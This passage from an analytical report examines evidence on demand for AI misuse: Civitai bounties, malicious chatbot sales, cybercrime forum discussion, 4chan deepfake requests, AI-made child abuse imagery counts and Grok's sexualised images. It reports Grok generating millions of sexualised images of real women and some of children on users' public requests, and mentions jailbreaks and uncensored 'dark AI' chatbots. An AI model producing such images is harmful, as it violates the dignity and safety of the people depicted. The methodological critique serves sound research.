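Dawoud and colleagues suggest that the closure of MrDeepFakes may explain the surge of new Fiverr sellers that summer. The timing fits, but they did not trace any seller from one site to the other. The products also differed, as MrDeepFakes specialised in celebrity videos while many of the Fiverr sellers offered invented influencers.

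### Bounties on Civitai

Civitai, a site for image models and LoRAs, lets users post "bounties", public requests with a reward for whoever best fulfils them. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) collected 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025, most of which (2,984) asked for a LoRA.

Bounties are better evidence of demand than listings because they are direct requests. Users had already awarded 84% of the bounties when the researchers collected them, so most requesters had accepted a submission.

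The researchers found 323 bounties for pictures or models of real people, of which 289 targeted women and 31 targeted men. Only 24 had an example image that Civitai had rated as adult. The researchers counted the other 299 as non-sexual, even if the text asked for sexual pictures. As with Civitai's celebrity models, a request with an innocent example can still have a sexual purpose, so the number of requests for NCII is probably between 24 and 323.

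A language model flagged possible requests for real people, and a person then checked them, confirming 299 of 315 among the non-sexual bounties (95%) and 24 of 31 among the sexual ones (77%). These percentages are the model's precision. Its recall on the full set is unknown. Recall was probably worse for sexual bounties, because the model saw only their titles and descriptions, not the pictures, and would have missed a request that identified a woman only by her photo.

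Consent was as hard to establish here as on Fiverr. In three bounties, the requesters said they were the subject. In another, the requester said the subject was his wife, but only after other users had questioned the request.

Sexual bounties paid $6.00 on average and other bounties $5.30, for a total of about $27,300. Ghosh and colleagues treat this total as a lower bound, because some requesters discussed paying several people outside the bounty system. A reward of a few dollars is weak evidence of how strongly someone wanted the result, since it may have been the going rate.

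Bounties also cover only people who couldn't find what they wanted. In roughly the same period, users could choose from tens of thousands of free celebrity models, by Hawkins and colleagues' count. Someone who wanted a model of a famous actress didn't need to post a bounty if one was already available. As the catalogue grew, bounties could have become rarer even if more people wanted such models.

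The most active 20% of requesters posted about 56% of the bounties for real people, so there were more bounties than people posting them.

Civitai banned bounties for depictions of real people in August 2024, nine months before it banned all models of them. Some requests continued after the first ban. Others may have become harder to spot, because requesters who knew the rule had a reason to leave out the person's name or move to private messages.

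### Malicious chatbots for sale in 2023

There is much less sales data on AI for cybercrime. The best-known count, now mostly of historical interest, comes from *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), which identified 212 malicious services based on language models in 2023. Only 14 were for sale, and the other 198 were chatbots that users had published on two public platforms. People sometimes cite the total as if all 212 were products on the criminal market.

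The researchers found the 14 services by searching nine underground markets and forums. Of the 13,353 listings they collected, only 25 were relevant, and one seller had posted 11 of those. By March 2024, 24 of the 25 listings were still up, but only four of the nine services the researchers had obtained still worked.

Some sellers were probably running scams. The researchers paid for ten services and never received three of them, and other customers complained of the same thing.

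Researchers traced payments for one service, which charged €109 a month, to two cryptocurrency addresses. They counted 84 payments between July and September 2023 and put the total at $28,325, which looks too high. Almost all of it comes from 0.241 bitcoin, which they valued at $26,783. Bitcoin traded at roughly $25,000 to $30,000 that summer, so the coins were worth about $6,000 to $7,200. With the other currency included, the total was probably nearer $11,000, about the price of 84 monthly subscriptions. The payments came from at most 84 customers, though the seller may also have used other addresses.

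The 198 free chatbots had more users. On the one platform that published usage figures, they averaged about 10,600 uses each, compared with about 3,800 for a sample of popular ordinary chatbots. The researchers picked candidates with a filter for sexual and other unsuitable text, then kept those that could produce working malware, phishing emails or scam websites when asked. The usage figures don't show what people asked for, and a chatbot used only for erotic stories would count as malicious if it could also write malware.

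In a later study of uncensored models, Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 listings from three of the same nine sites and found 32 relevant ones. That is 0.2% of the listings, the same share as in 2023, but the market may still have changed. The earlier search used general terms for language models, while the later one used the names of particular uncensored models and would have missed sellers who kept the model's name secret.

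The later listings hint at a reason sales may understate demand. In 12 of the 32, users were explaining how to build a free alternative to the paid services rather than selling anything. Anyone who followed their instructions would be missing from the sales data.

Counting customers is difficult even when an app has a public community. On the chat server of one erotic role-play app, Lin and colleagues found 183 accounts whose owners said they had paid for a subscription, while the server's statistics showed more than 14,000 active users. At the lowest price of $19.99 a month, monthly revenue would be about $3,700 with 183 subscribers and about $280,000 with 14,000.

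## Discussion on cybercrime forums

Forum posts show parts of misuse that sales data leave out, because people may ask about a criminal chatbot without ever buying one, and buyers sometimes come back to complain. But people also post jokes, adverts and news links, so a count of posts that mention AI means little until someone has read a fair number of them.

For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) probably read more forum discussion than any other researchers so far. They used CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages from over 15 years. Anyone can join the forums they studied, where members discuss search-engine spam, video-game cheating and romance scams as well as hacking.

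### From 100 million posts to 3,203 threads

Hughes and colleagues searched the archive for 13 terms, including "GPT", "Claude", "prompt", "model" and "AI", and collected every thread with at least one matching post. Of the 808,526 threads they found, 710,631 (88%) had started before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some of these earlier threads were about older kinds of machine learning, but most were probably false matches, such as threads about a phone model or a command prompt.

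The researchers dropped the older threads, which left 97,895, the latest from December 2025. Many of these must also be false matches, because people kept discussing phone models after 2022. The researchers then ran a topic model, software that turns each thread into a list of numbers representing its meaning and groups threads with similar numbers. It found 122 topics, and the researchers judged only 11 to be about AI. Other topics included welcoming new members.

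No AI topic passed 100 threads in any month. The sample averaged about 2,600 threads a month, so even the busiest AI topic never reached 4% of that average.

Two researchers also read 3,203 threads closely. They drew 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 from across the topics. A language model picked the remaining 2,603. One of the researchers read more than 20,000 other discussions to understand the forums better.

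### Threads the topic model missed

The topic model put any thread that resembled too few others into a leftover group. To see how much this mattered, Hughes and colleagues looked at six boards devoted to AI on one site. Nearly every thread there should have been assigned to an AI topic, but 43.7% went into the leftover group.

Recall on these boards was therefore at most about 56%, and lower if the model put some of the other threads into topics unrelated to AI. If the model missed the same share of threads everywhere, a topic with 100 threads in a month would actually have had about 178, which is still a small number for so large an archive.

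The error probably differs between subjects, though. Topic counts are better for following established subjects than for noticing new ones, because a topic needed at least ten similar threads. A new kind of misuse that came up in only six threads would have gone into the leftover group.

### Threads a language model chose

For the largest part of the close reading, the researchers used a small open-weight model to search all 97,895 threads for discussions of "vibe coding" (having an AI write software from plain-language instructions). The model also labeled what people said about it in each thread. It rejected 97.3% of the threads, and about 80% of those it kept were relevant.

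But its specific labels were almost always wrong. It labelled 106 threads as showing that AI coding had helped someone overcome a barrier, and 244 as showing that it had changed how someone worked. Policymakers would want to know both figures, but anyone who published them without reading the threads would have published errors.

Even the relevant threads that the model selected gave a false picture of the forums. They were longer and more detailed than the rest, and nearly all were about coding, because the prompt asked for that. The researchers wrote that such tools "can largely only give you what you already know to ask for". The random samples contained other uses of AI that were far more common and that the model had not selected at all, so someone who read only the model's selection would have concluded that forum members mainly use AI to write code.

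A random sample avoids this bias but can easily miss rare events. If one thread in 100 described a certain kind of misuse, 300 random threads would include about three of them, with a 5% chance of including none. If only one in 1,000 did, that chance would be 74%. The extra 20,000 discussions make such a miss less likely, although a single reader could not study that many closely.

### Interest, attempts and useful adoption

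Dark AI chatbots attracted a lot of attention on these forums. Many people asked for free access, and users speculated in long threads about the future of AI-driven crime. But Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that these chatbots had helped anyone learn to hack or build a working tool. Many reviewers called them useless. People who said they had developed one of the most publicised chatbots wrote that it was nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT.

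Interest, attempted use and useful adoption are separate things, and each can rise while another falls:

| | Evidence on a forum | Dark AI | AI-written web spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | Threads and mentions | High in 2023, lower since 2024 | Early peak, then a steady decline |
| Attempted use | Requests for access, accounts of trying | Many requests for free access | Members compared methods |
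| Useful adoption | Repeated use, working products, income | Hardly any accounts | Fairly common, with a lot of manual work |

Web spam shows why a decline in forum discussion can be misleading. Forum members fill websites with AI-written articles to earn advertising money. They discussed this practice most in the months after ChatGPT came out, and less and less after that. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the methods had started to work, so people no longer needed to ask about them. That is plausible, but members also complained that Google's AI summaries were taking their visitors, so some may have given up. The number of threads would fall in either case, so it can't show whether people were still using the methods.

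Most of the useful adoption was in schemes that earn very little per page or per victim and already depended on automation. People used mainstream chatbots and image generators to produce spam blogs and e-books, run social media bots and talk to the targets of romance scams. Skilled programmers also found AI helpful for ordinary coding, but many of their success stories came from day jobs and hobby projects, so a post on a crime forum that praises an AI coding assistant is not necessarily about crime.

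The three measures also differ in what they show about misuse demand. Someone who asks for a criminal chatbot and gets useless code from it still wanted to misuse AI. Hughes and colleagues' main conclusion, that AI had not seriously disrupted hacking, is about useful adoption, so it isn't evidence that few people want to misuse AI. The requests are better evidence of demand, though not of strong demand, since so many people wanted the tool for free. Some may have wanted it mostly for fun. Hughes and colleagues compare playing with dark AI to other ways newcomers act out being hackers, such as buying trivial criminal services.

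Better safeguards could make demand for jailbreaks appear to rise sharply even if the number of people seeking them stays the same, because people have to ask again when a method stops working. From late 2024, forum members complained that most methods stopped working within a week. Suppose 100 people each want a working jailbreak all year. If each method lasts six months, they need to ask about 200 times in total. If each lasts a week, they might ask 5,200 times.

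Prices could usefully supplement these counts. In 2023, one forum member offered AI-made nude images of "any girl" for $1 each, or 90 for $75. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices to see whether safeguards work, since people would pay more for images that are harder to make. An analyst would have to account for cheaper computing and competition from nudify sites, both of which push prices down.

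### What changed in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026, which brought the sample to 175,290 threads. That is 77,395 more than seven months earlier, an increase of about 11,000 a month compared with 2,600 before. This fourfold difference doesn't necessarily mean that forum activity rose, because the new total covers the whole period since November 2022 and would include any older threads that the archive had added in the meantime. The researchers don't present the increase as growth in misuse, and it shouldn't be interpreted that way.

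Their reading did find that forum members took up Anthropic's Claude for coding on a large scale from January, at about the same time as the software industry did. They mostly used it for the ordinary software that an illegal business needs, not for malware. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and many people who finished a project with AI couldn't make money from the project.

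New requests and adverts also appeared. Members offered to remove the watermarks that mainstream image generators add, advertised their skill with AI, and sold access to Claude that often turned out to be fake. Adverts can therefore increase without a matching increase in supply, although scammers presumably choose products that people want.

The evidence for 2026 is thinner than for the earlier period. A language model picked 548 of the 575 threads the researchers read, and only 27 came solely from the other two sampling methods. The earlier comparison showed that a language model's choices exaggerated the importance of coding, so some of the apparent shift towards coding in 2026 may come from the sampling. The shift is probably real, because it matches what happened in legitimate software work, but the sample can't show how large it was relative to spam and fraud.

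### Counts of "mentions" by security companies

Security companies publish much bigger numbers. Flashpoint (2026), which sells intelligence from criminal forums and chat channels, announced in March that "AI-related illicit discussions" had risen by 1,500% in one month, from 362,000 in November 2025 to more than 6 million in December. The OECD's *Agentic AI Drives Surge in Global Cybercrime, Identity Theft, and Ransomware* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents, misreported this rise in discussions as "a 1,500% surge in AI-enabled cybercrime".

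Flashpoint's other counts make the December figure look less like a turning point:

| Period | Flashpoint's count of AI posts or mentions | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| January to May 2025 | Over 2.5 million | 500,000 |
| November 2025 | 362,000 | 362,000 |
| December 2025 | Over 6 million | 6 million |
| January to June 2026 | Over 22 million | 3.7 million |
| All of 2025, as reported in the press | Over 1.5 billion | 125 million |

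The first row comes from Enterprise Security Tech and the last from Help Net Security's *Agentic attack chains advance as infostealers flood criminal markets*. The last row can't be measuring the same thing as the others, because if December was the peak, with 6 million discussions, the whole year had at most 72 million.

If the remaining rows are comparable, November was a quiet month, which makes the rise look steeper, and the average for early 2026 was almost 40% below December. A burst of automated adverts or a change in the channels Flashpoint monitored seems more likely than criminals becoming 16 times as interested in AI in four weeks and then losing much of that interest. According to the midyear edition of Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), the 22 million posts include adverts, and the channels where sellers offer criminal AI, mainly Telegram, are heavily spammed.

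Flashpoint gives the size of its archive (3.9 petabytes) but not the total number of posts it collected, so outsiders can't work out what share mentioned AI. For comparison, in November 2025 a competing security company, Flare, collected about 150,000 posts a day from 170 forums and 29 marketplaces, or roughly 4.5 million a month on all subjects. Flashpoint's 6 million mentions of AI exceed that, so most of them probably came from chat channels, where one bot can post the same advert thousands of times.

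For *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) collected 373,024 posts and comments from nine fraud-related communities on one of the largest English-language dark-web forums, covering February 2018 to January 2026. After ChatGPT's release, the number of posts and comments mentioning AI rose about 20-fold, from 1.4 to 29.1 a month, but they made up only 0.30% of the total over the whole period. The data therefore support both the claim that mentions of AI rose by over 1,900% and the claim that fraudsters hardly talk about AI.

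The search terms also explain part of the twentyfold rise, because many of the 32 expressions are names of products released around the same time as ChatGPT or later. The most common match was "ChatGPT" itself, a name that did not exist in 2019.

Sundriyal and colleagues found 109 matches for the names of criminal chatbots, about three per 10,000 posts and comments. Most talk of AI (62%) was in the hacking community. The two communities about defrauding banks and laundering money together had eight mentions in almost 17,700 posts and comments. This fits Hughes and colleagues' finding that people talked about AI more than they used it. However, these communities are small, and people who commit fraud may arrange the details in private messages.

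Most mentions are also irrelevant to any particular question. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) used Flare's AI search tool to find threads on malicious uses of AI from the first seven months of 2025. The tool returned 12,707 threads, and the researchers kept 163 (1.3%) after checking summaries of them all. They excluded threads about AI pornography and NCII as outside their topic, so 1.3% is not the search's precision for misuse demand as a whole. But for their question, reporting all 12,707 would have overstated the number of relevant threads by a factor of about 78.

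Percentages without a starting number are even less informative. SiliconANGLE's *Malicious AI tool mentions surge 200% across dark web channels in 2024* (2025) reports a count by the security company KELA, but Hughes and colleagues saw discussion of dark AI decline from early 2024. Both findings can be right if sellers advertised more while forum members lost interest, in which case KELA's figure would mostly reflect supply.

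Findings also depend on how much of the underground each source covers. BI.ZONE's *Threat Zone 2026* (2026) draws on about 7,400 posts, compared with Flashpoint's 22 million. BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* (2026) describes discussion of the subject as sporadic before 2025, but Hughes and colleagues found plenty in 2023. The growth BI.ZONE reports may be real on the forums it watches, but it can't be true of the whole underground.

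All these companies sell protection or intelligence, so they benefit when customers are worried. Flashpoint's midyear report advises defenders to use "primary source intelligence", which is Flashpoint's product. In a press release that August, Flashpoint (2026) presented the 22 million discussions, along with figures for stolen passwords and ransomware, as proof that AI-driven attacks had moved "from experimentation to operational deployment". None of those figures measures how many attacks used AI. Flashpoint's monthly *AI Threat Report* (2026) again described rapid growth in AI-related discussion for October.

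Companies that describe what the posts contain tend to be more cautious. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) concludes that criminals use AI to speed up routine tasks and, contrary to expectations, have not embraced autonomous hacking. ReliaQuest finds that much of the underground market sells access to existing models because building a good offensive tool is expensive and difficult. Sophos says in *AI in the underground* that it has not verified sellers' claims about what their tools can do. These firms would gain from a more alarming story, which makes their agreement with Hughes and colleagues more convincing.

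### Criminals who don't post

The best argument against relying on forums is that the most capable criminals have good reasons to keep quiet. Someone who finds a profitable use for AI would lose the advantage and attract the police by sharing it. CrimeBB's open forums are full of beginners, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not cover invitation-only groups, larger criminal organisations or people who communicate only in private.

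Dupont and colleagues partly fill this gap, because their 21 forums include some that admit members only by invitation or after vetting. They rated 32% of the threads as showing a high level of technical expertise. Even so, they describe criminals' use of AI in the first half of 2025 as experimental curiosity. Participants distrusted criminal chatbots and suspected they were scams, police traps or a way to steal from the buyer. The 27 such products were mostly obscure, and only six were mentioned more than twice.

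This makes it less likely that Hughes and colleagues missed a revolution among skilled criminals before mid-2025. It doesn't rule one out, since members of vetted forums can also keep their best methods to themselves. Police and security analysts maintain false identities on these forums and have to post regularly to be believed, so part of the interest in criminal AI may come from them. One of the three authors works for Flare, which supplied the data.

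Hughes and colleagues reply that a working method would eventually leave traces. People on these forums usually turn successful techniques into guides, tools and services for sale, and the researchers found almost no such market for AI-assisted hacking. The guides to homemade criminal chatbots that Lin and colleagues found are an exception, but they don't show that the chatbots worked well.

The reply is reasonable for specialised tools but weaker for general ones. When forum members asked for certain AI bots, others told them to use mainstream companies' products, which could already do most of the job. If an ordinary subscription is enough, nobody needs to sell a criminal version, so the lack of a market is weak evidence about demand.

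Flashpoint similarly says in its midyear report that criminals increasingly run models on their own computers and no longer need help from forums. If so, people would post less as they used AI more, and Flashpoint's count of mentions would be a poor measure of the threat. Flashpoint hasn't published its evidence for this shift, but the idea fits what Hughes and colleagues suspect happened with web spam.

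AI companies can see some misuse that doesn't appear on forums, and their reports on banned accounts describe serious cases. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed attackers becoming more productive in reconnaissance, deception and malware development in late 2025. A few groups of such attackers could do more damage than thousands of beginners, so a low number of forum threads doesn't show that the risk is low.

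Sceptics, too, can overstate the forum evidence. The University of Edinburgh titled its press summary of Hughes and colleagues' study *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, but that headline no longer fits the paper, which describes wide adoption of AI coding from January 2026. The paper's data end in July 2026, so they can't show what criminals have done with the more capable models released since.

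## Forums where people request abusive images

Someone who posts a photo of a woman and asks strangers to digitally undress her has stated what they want and who the target is, which a search or download does not establish. Some requests are jokes, and a few posters may have the subject's consent, but the share that reflects real demand for abusive images should still be much higher than for searches or downloads.

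The main weakness of public forum data is that it leaves out people who ask in private chats, use a nudify site or make the images themselves. Most posters are also anonymous, so ten requests could come from ten people or from one. Because asking is free and takes a minute, a request is weak evidence of how strongly someone wants the image.

### Six weeks on a 4chan board

*From Celebrities to Anyone*, by Chi Cui, Yixin Wu and Yang Zhang, uses 3,661 threads collected from a 4chan board where people request sexual images. The threads cover 41 days, from 27 January to 8 March 2026, and contain 80,366 posts. The researchers classed 24,105 of the attached files (15,902 images and 8,203 videos) as AI-made sexual imagery of real people.

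They used automatic classifiers for most of this work, and tested some of them better than others:

| Task | Reported accuracy on material from the board |
|---|---|
| Find sexual images | None |
| Find fully AI-made images | None |
| Find photos in which AI replaced only the clothing | Perfect score on 42 images |
| Find AI-made sexual videos | No classifier: all videos counted, after over 98% of a sample of 200 qualified |
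| Tell celebrities from private individuals | 88% on 100 images |
| Find requests | 95% on 200 posts |
| Match requests to answers | None |

A perfect score on 42 images is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%. The two untested image classifiers are a bigger concern, because 13,539 of the 15,902 images were counted using only their output. They also can't distinguish real women from invented ones in AI-made pictures. They would count an invented woman as a real person, and probably as a private individual, because nobody would recognise her.

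The requests avoid this problem, because most start from a photo or a name:

| | Celebrities | Private individuals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 4,261 | 12,615 | 16,876 |
| Answered | 1,074 | 2,740 | 3,814 |
| Share answered | 25.2% | 21.7% | 22.6% |

People requested abusive images of private individuals almost three times as often as of celebrities. This finding is fairly robust, since private individuals would still account for about 63% of all requests even if the classifier had failed to recognise celebrities in 12% of them.

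The total number of requests is less certain. The classifier was 95% accurate, so it mislabeled about 4,000 of the 80,366 posts. The true total could be anywhere from about 12,900, if every error was a false alarm, to about 20,900, if every error was a missed request.

The share of requests that got an answer could also be too low or too high. Cui and colleagues think it is too low, because their face-matching software fails on unclear pictures. But they counted a request as answered if any fake in the same thread showed the same person, so a single picture could count as an answer to several requests, or to a request its maker had never read. This is more likely with celebrities, which may explain why requests for them had a slightly higher answer rate.

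The researchers conclude that users mostly target people in their own social circles. Their data don't quite show this, because the classifier can't distinguish a colleague from a stranger whose photo the user saved from Instagram. It may also fail to identify minor influencers, whom the researchers count as celebrities if they have more than 10,000 followers.

The number of people who made the requests is unknown because 91% of posts on the board were anonymous. The 16,876 requests could have come from about 5,600 people who posted three each or from about 560 who posted 30 each. The researchers found no answer to more than three-quarters of the requests, and people who get no answer have a reason to ask again. A shortage of willing producers could therefore increase the number of requests even if no more people were making them.

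### Active producers attract requests

Cui and colleagues found 61 users who posted under a name and shared at least five fakes each. Together they posted 4,981 items, about a fifth of the total, and the most active user posted 780. Some anonymous users may also be frequent producers.

Active producers started the five threads with the most requests, and requests across the six weeks peaked when the busiest producer opened new threads. The researchers conclude that having a producer present increases the number of requests.

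Requests do seem to rise when producers are active, but that doesn't mean producers create the desire for the images. Someone may want an image for weeks and ask only when a producer is around to make it. The busiest producer may also choose to open threads when the board is busy. It would help to know whether requests fell below their usual level after each peak, which would mean that people were mostly changing when they asked. In either case, the number of requests depends on supply, and could drop sharply because one producer took a holiday.

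Producers also influence whom people ask for. One accepted requests only for Asian women who were private individuals. Another was more likely to choose requests that gave the woman's name and her relationship to the requester. Favoring such requests adds to the harm by attaching a real identity to the image. It also makes the requests less reliable as data, because a requester might invent a relationship to improve his chances.

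### People who make their own

*It Takes a Forum* (2026) gives some idea of how many people a count of requests misses. The study labelled 282,154 4chan posts by the poster's role, and a post could have several labels. It found 80,856 posts by people who generate images and 9,780 by people seeking content, or about eight to one. These figures count posts rather than people, and one producer can post hundreds of times. But even if there were only as many producers as requesters, a count of requesters would miss half of the people in the two groups on this site.

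Some requests are also for tools. Of the 25,971 requests in that study, 31% mentioned a resource such as a model, a LoRA or a file-sharing service. Mentions of these resources rose briefly in July and August 2025, after Civitai removed its models of real people. By early 2026, users of the board that Cui and colleagues studied were linking to an archive of deleted models. Hugging Face or Civitai had removed 63% of the sexual models that the researchers traced there, but people could still download them.

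The share of posts that count as requests varies widely between studies. Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro studied the same board in 2025 for *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) and found a share four times as high as Cui and colleagues did:

| Study | Posts | Share that were requests |
|---|---|---|
| *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* | A sample from the board in 2025 | 86% |
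| ISD | Posts collected by keyword from one 4chan board, December 2025 to March 2026 | 43% |
| Cui and colleagues | All posts in 3,661 threads, early 2026 | 21% |
| *It Takes a Forum* | 282,154 posts on 4chan | 9% |

Users are unlikely to have changed that much in a year. A sample of opening posts will contain more requests than one that also includes replies such as "thanks" and "bump", and a keyword search finds posts that use the words common in requests. Applying the 86% share to Cui and colleagues' 80,366 posts would give about 69,000 requests instead of 17,000.

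Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also found that after MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025, posting on the board rose well above the level they estimated it would otherwise have reached. It looks as if users moved to the board from the closed site, but it is hard to say how much of the rise came from the closure, because two other events fell within the same three weeks. A hack took 4chan offline in mid-April, and the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act at the end of that month.

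### Did targets shift from celebrities to private individuals?

According to Cui and colleagues, private individuals now make up 55.8% of targets, compared with 4.7% in "prior studies". They don't say which study the 4.7% comes from. The earlier work they discuss covers MrDeepFakes, which allowed only celebrities as targets, and models on hosting sites, most of which also depict celebrities.

A site that bans fakes of private individuals will have few of them even if its users want more. Suppose that in 2023 private individuals appeared in 5% of the fakes on MrDeepFakes and 55% of those on 4chan, and that neither share changed afterwards. Comparing MrDeepFakes in 2023 with 4chan in 2026 would falsely show an elevenfold rise.

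Requests on a board may also lean towards private individuals because, as with Civitai's bounties, people who want images of celebrities have less need to ask. The sexual models that users shared on the board included 864 LoRAs of particular people, and 98.6% of these depicted female celebrities, so someone who wants a fake of a neighbour is unlikely to find a ready-made model.

The 55.8% figure is uncertain. If the celebrity classifier was wrong about 12% of the files and all its errors went in the same direction, the true share could be as low as 44% or as high as 68%. The figure is also a share of images and videos, not of people. The researchers found 2,700 different celebrities, who appeared in about four items each. If private individuals appeared in two items each, they would make up about 71% of the people targeted.

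Some shift toward private individuals is still likely, because newer tools need only one photo of a person. Training a LoRA of a particular person took about 20, which favoured celebrities. Private individuals also appear more often in videos (60%) than in still images (53%), and people can now make videos from a single photo. Researchers could measure the shift by running the same classifiers on archived threads from the same board in 2022 or 2023.

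### What people say they want the images for

People who request abusive images sometimes say why they want them, which no other indicator records. ISD collected 109,972 posts about sexual deepfakes from more than 30 platforms between December 2025 and early March 2026. Its analysts used keywords to select posts from 4chan and other platforms, then read them to identify motives.

Many requesters wanted sexual gratification, often involving someone they knew. Others wanted to hurt the person. One asked for fakes of a teacher so that she would lose her job. Another wanted to leak a fake into the group chat of a woman he accused of ruining his friend's life, and promised "updates to the fallout". Some asked for scenes that would make the woman look humiliated. Producers' motives included money and the admiration of users, who called them "wizards".

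ISD concludes that power and control are more fundamental motives than sexual desire. Its examples show that these motives exist, but not how common they are, because it did not count them. The figures it does give are small. In the broader sample, 45 posts mentioned "my girlfriend" and 30 "my ex" as the target. Three common slurs against women appeared in at most 860 of 36,203 posts on 4chan, X and Bluesky, or 2.4%. Many requests are too short to reveal a motive. People who explain themselves are writing for an audience that rewards cruelty, while a man who plans to blackmail someone has good reason not to mention it.

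The law may now also deter people from posting requests publicly. Requesting such an image of an adult without consent became an offence in the UK on 6 February 2026, ten days into the period that Cui and colleagues studied. British users who moved to private chats would no longer be counted, even if they wanted the images just as much.

### AI-made child sexual abuse images

Child sexual abuse images are illegal to view in many countries, so few outsiders can study the forums where people share them. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images online and gets them removed, is one organisation that can. According to its report *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), users posted 20,254 AI-generated images on one dark-web forum in September 2023.

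Analysts set aside 9,146 of these images because they showed no children or were clearly not criminal, and examined the other 11,108. They judged 2,978 to be criminal under UK law, about 15% of all the AI images posted.

The foundation repeated the exercise from 9 March to 7 April 2024, according to the Youth Justice Legal Centre's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025). Analysts assessed more than 12,000 new images, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse a ‘stark vision of the future’*. This figure should be compared with the 11,108 images they assessed the first time, because comparing it with 20,254 would wrongly suggest a fall of 40%. The Internet Watch Foundation's *More AI-generated child sex abuse material is being posted online* (2024) reports 3,512 criminal images and videos, 18% more than in the first count.

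The foundation's latest totals come from its hotline, which handles public reports and its analysts' own searches across the internet, so they don't continue the forum series. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* gives the 2024 figures for reports and for images and videos combined. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) gives the number of videos in 2024 and most of the 2025 figures. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154% in a year* (2026) gives the number of reports for 2025.

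| Realistic AI-made material | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| Images and videos | 7,063 | 8,029 | +14% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | 265 times as many |
| Still images, by subtraction | about 7,050 | 4,586 | −35% |

Depending on the row, the problem grew enormously, grew slightly or shrank. The clearest change is the rise in videos, which followed a big improvement in the tools. None of the rows measures how many people were involved. A single report can cover a page with hundreds of images, and the totals depend on where analysts choose to look.

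Image counts are a particularly poor guide to the number of people posting because making another image takes little effort. A computer that produced one picture every ten seconds would make 20,254 in less than two and a half days. The Internet Watch Foundation notes that large batches in its first count came from "the same few perpetrators". A rise from 3,000 images to 6,000 could mean that twice as many people were posting, or that one person had started making images faster.

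Viewers evidently outnumbered producers. The threads devoted to AI-made abuse images that users started that September had 261,920 views. That would be about 5,200 people if each viewed the threads 50 times, or about 520 if each viewed them 500 times. Some of these visitors asked for images or models of particular children, and such requests are much better evidence of demand for misuse than views are. The foundation could narrow the range of estimates considerably by publishing how many accounts posted images and how many requested them.

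People who generate images on their own computers and never share them don't appear in any of these counts. On one forum that analysts examined in December 2025, users could choose from 202 models, some of which reproduced the likeness of known victims. The hotline may also be missing more of the images that people do share. Analysts label an image as AI-made only when its source or metadata indicates this, so as the images become more realistic, more of them may be counted as ordinary photographs.

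## Checking the indicators against direct evidence

Some sources are closer to actual use than searches, downloads or forum posts are. People sometimes make requests to an AI model in public, AI companies keep records of what users ask for, and survey respondents report what they have done. These sources can supply numbers that the public indicators lack, such as how many requests a typical person makes.

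### Three million images in 11 days

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on his social network, X. Users could reply to someone's photo, mention Grok and ask for a change, and Grok would post the result in the same thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, note that making and spreading a sexual fake used to take four steps: finding a tool, finding a photo, generating the image in private and posting it somewhere. On X, a single reply replaced all four. It also left a public record of the request, which a nudify site never does.

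The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) gives the best-known estimate of what followed. The nonprofit used an AI tool to classify a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok posted between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the tool classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. Applying that share to the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted in the period gave an estimate of 3,002,712 sexualised images.

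Sampling error accounts for very little of the uncertainty in the total. If the classifier was right, a random sample of that size would typically give a total within about 30,000 of the true figure. The estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less certain because it is based on only 101 images, which gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

The definition of a sexualised image matters much more. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the count included any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, and the researchers did not look at the prompts. A picture of an invented woman in a swimsuit would count, and so would a picture a user requested of himself in swimming trunks. It is therefore unknown how many of the estimated 3 million sexualised images were NCII.

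Other researchers made their own estimates:

| Source | Images examined | Dates | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or 3.0 million |
| The New York Times | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| AI Forensics | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
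| Genevieve Oh | One day's images | Early January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | About 6,700 an hour |

The second row comes from Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. They used one model to find images of women and another to classify those images as sexual or not. They then checked a selection by hand and applied the result to the 4.4 million images posted from 31 December to 8 January. The third row comes from Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, and the fourth from Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

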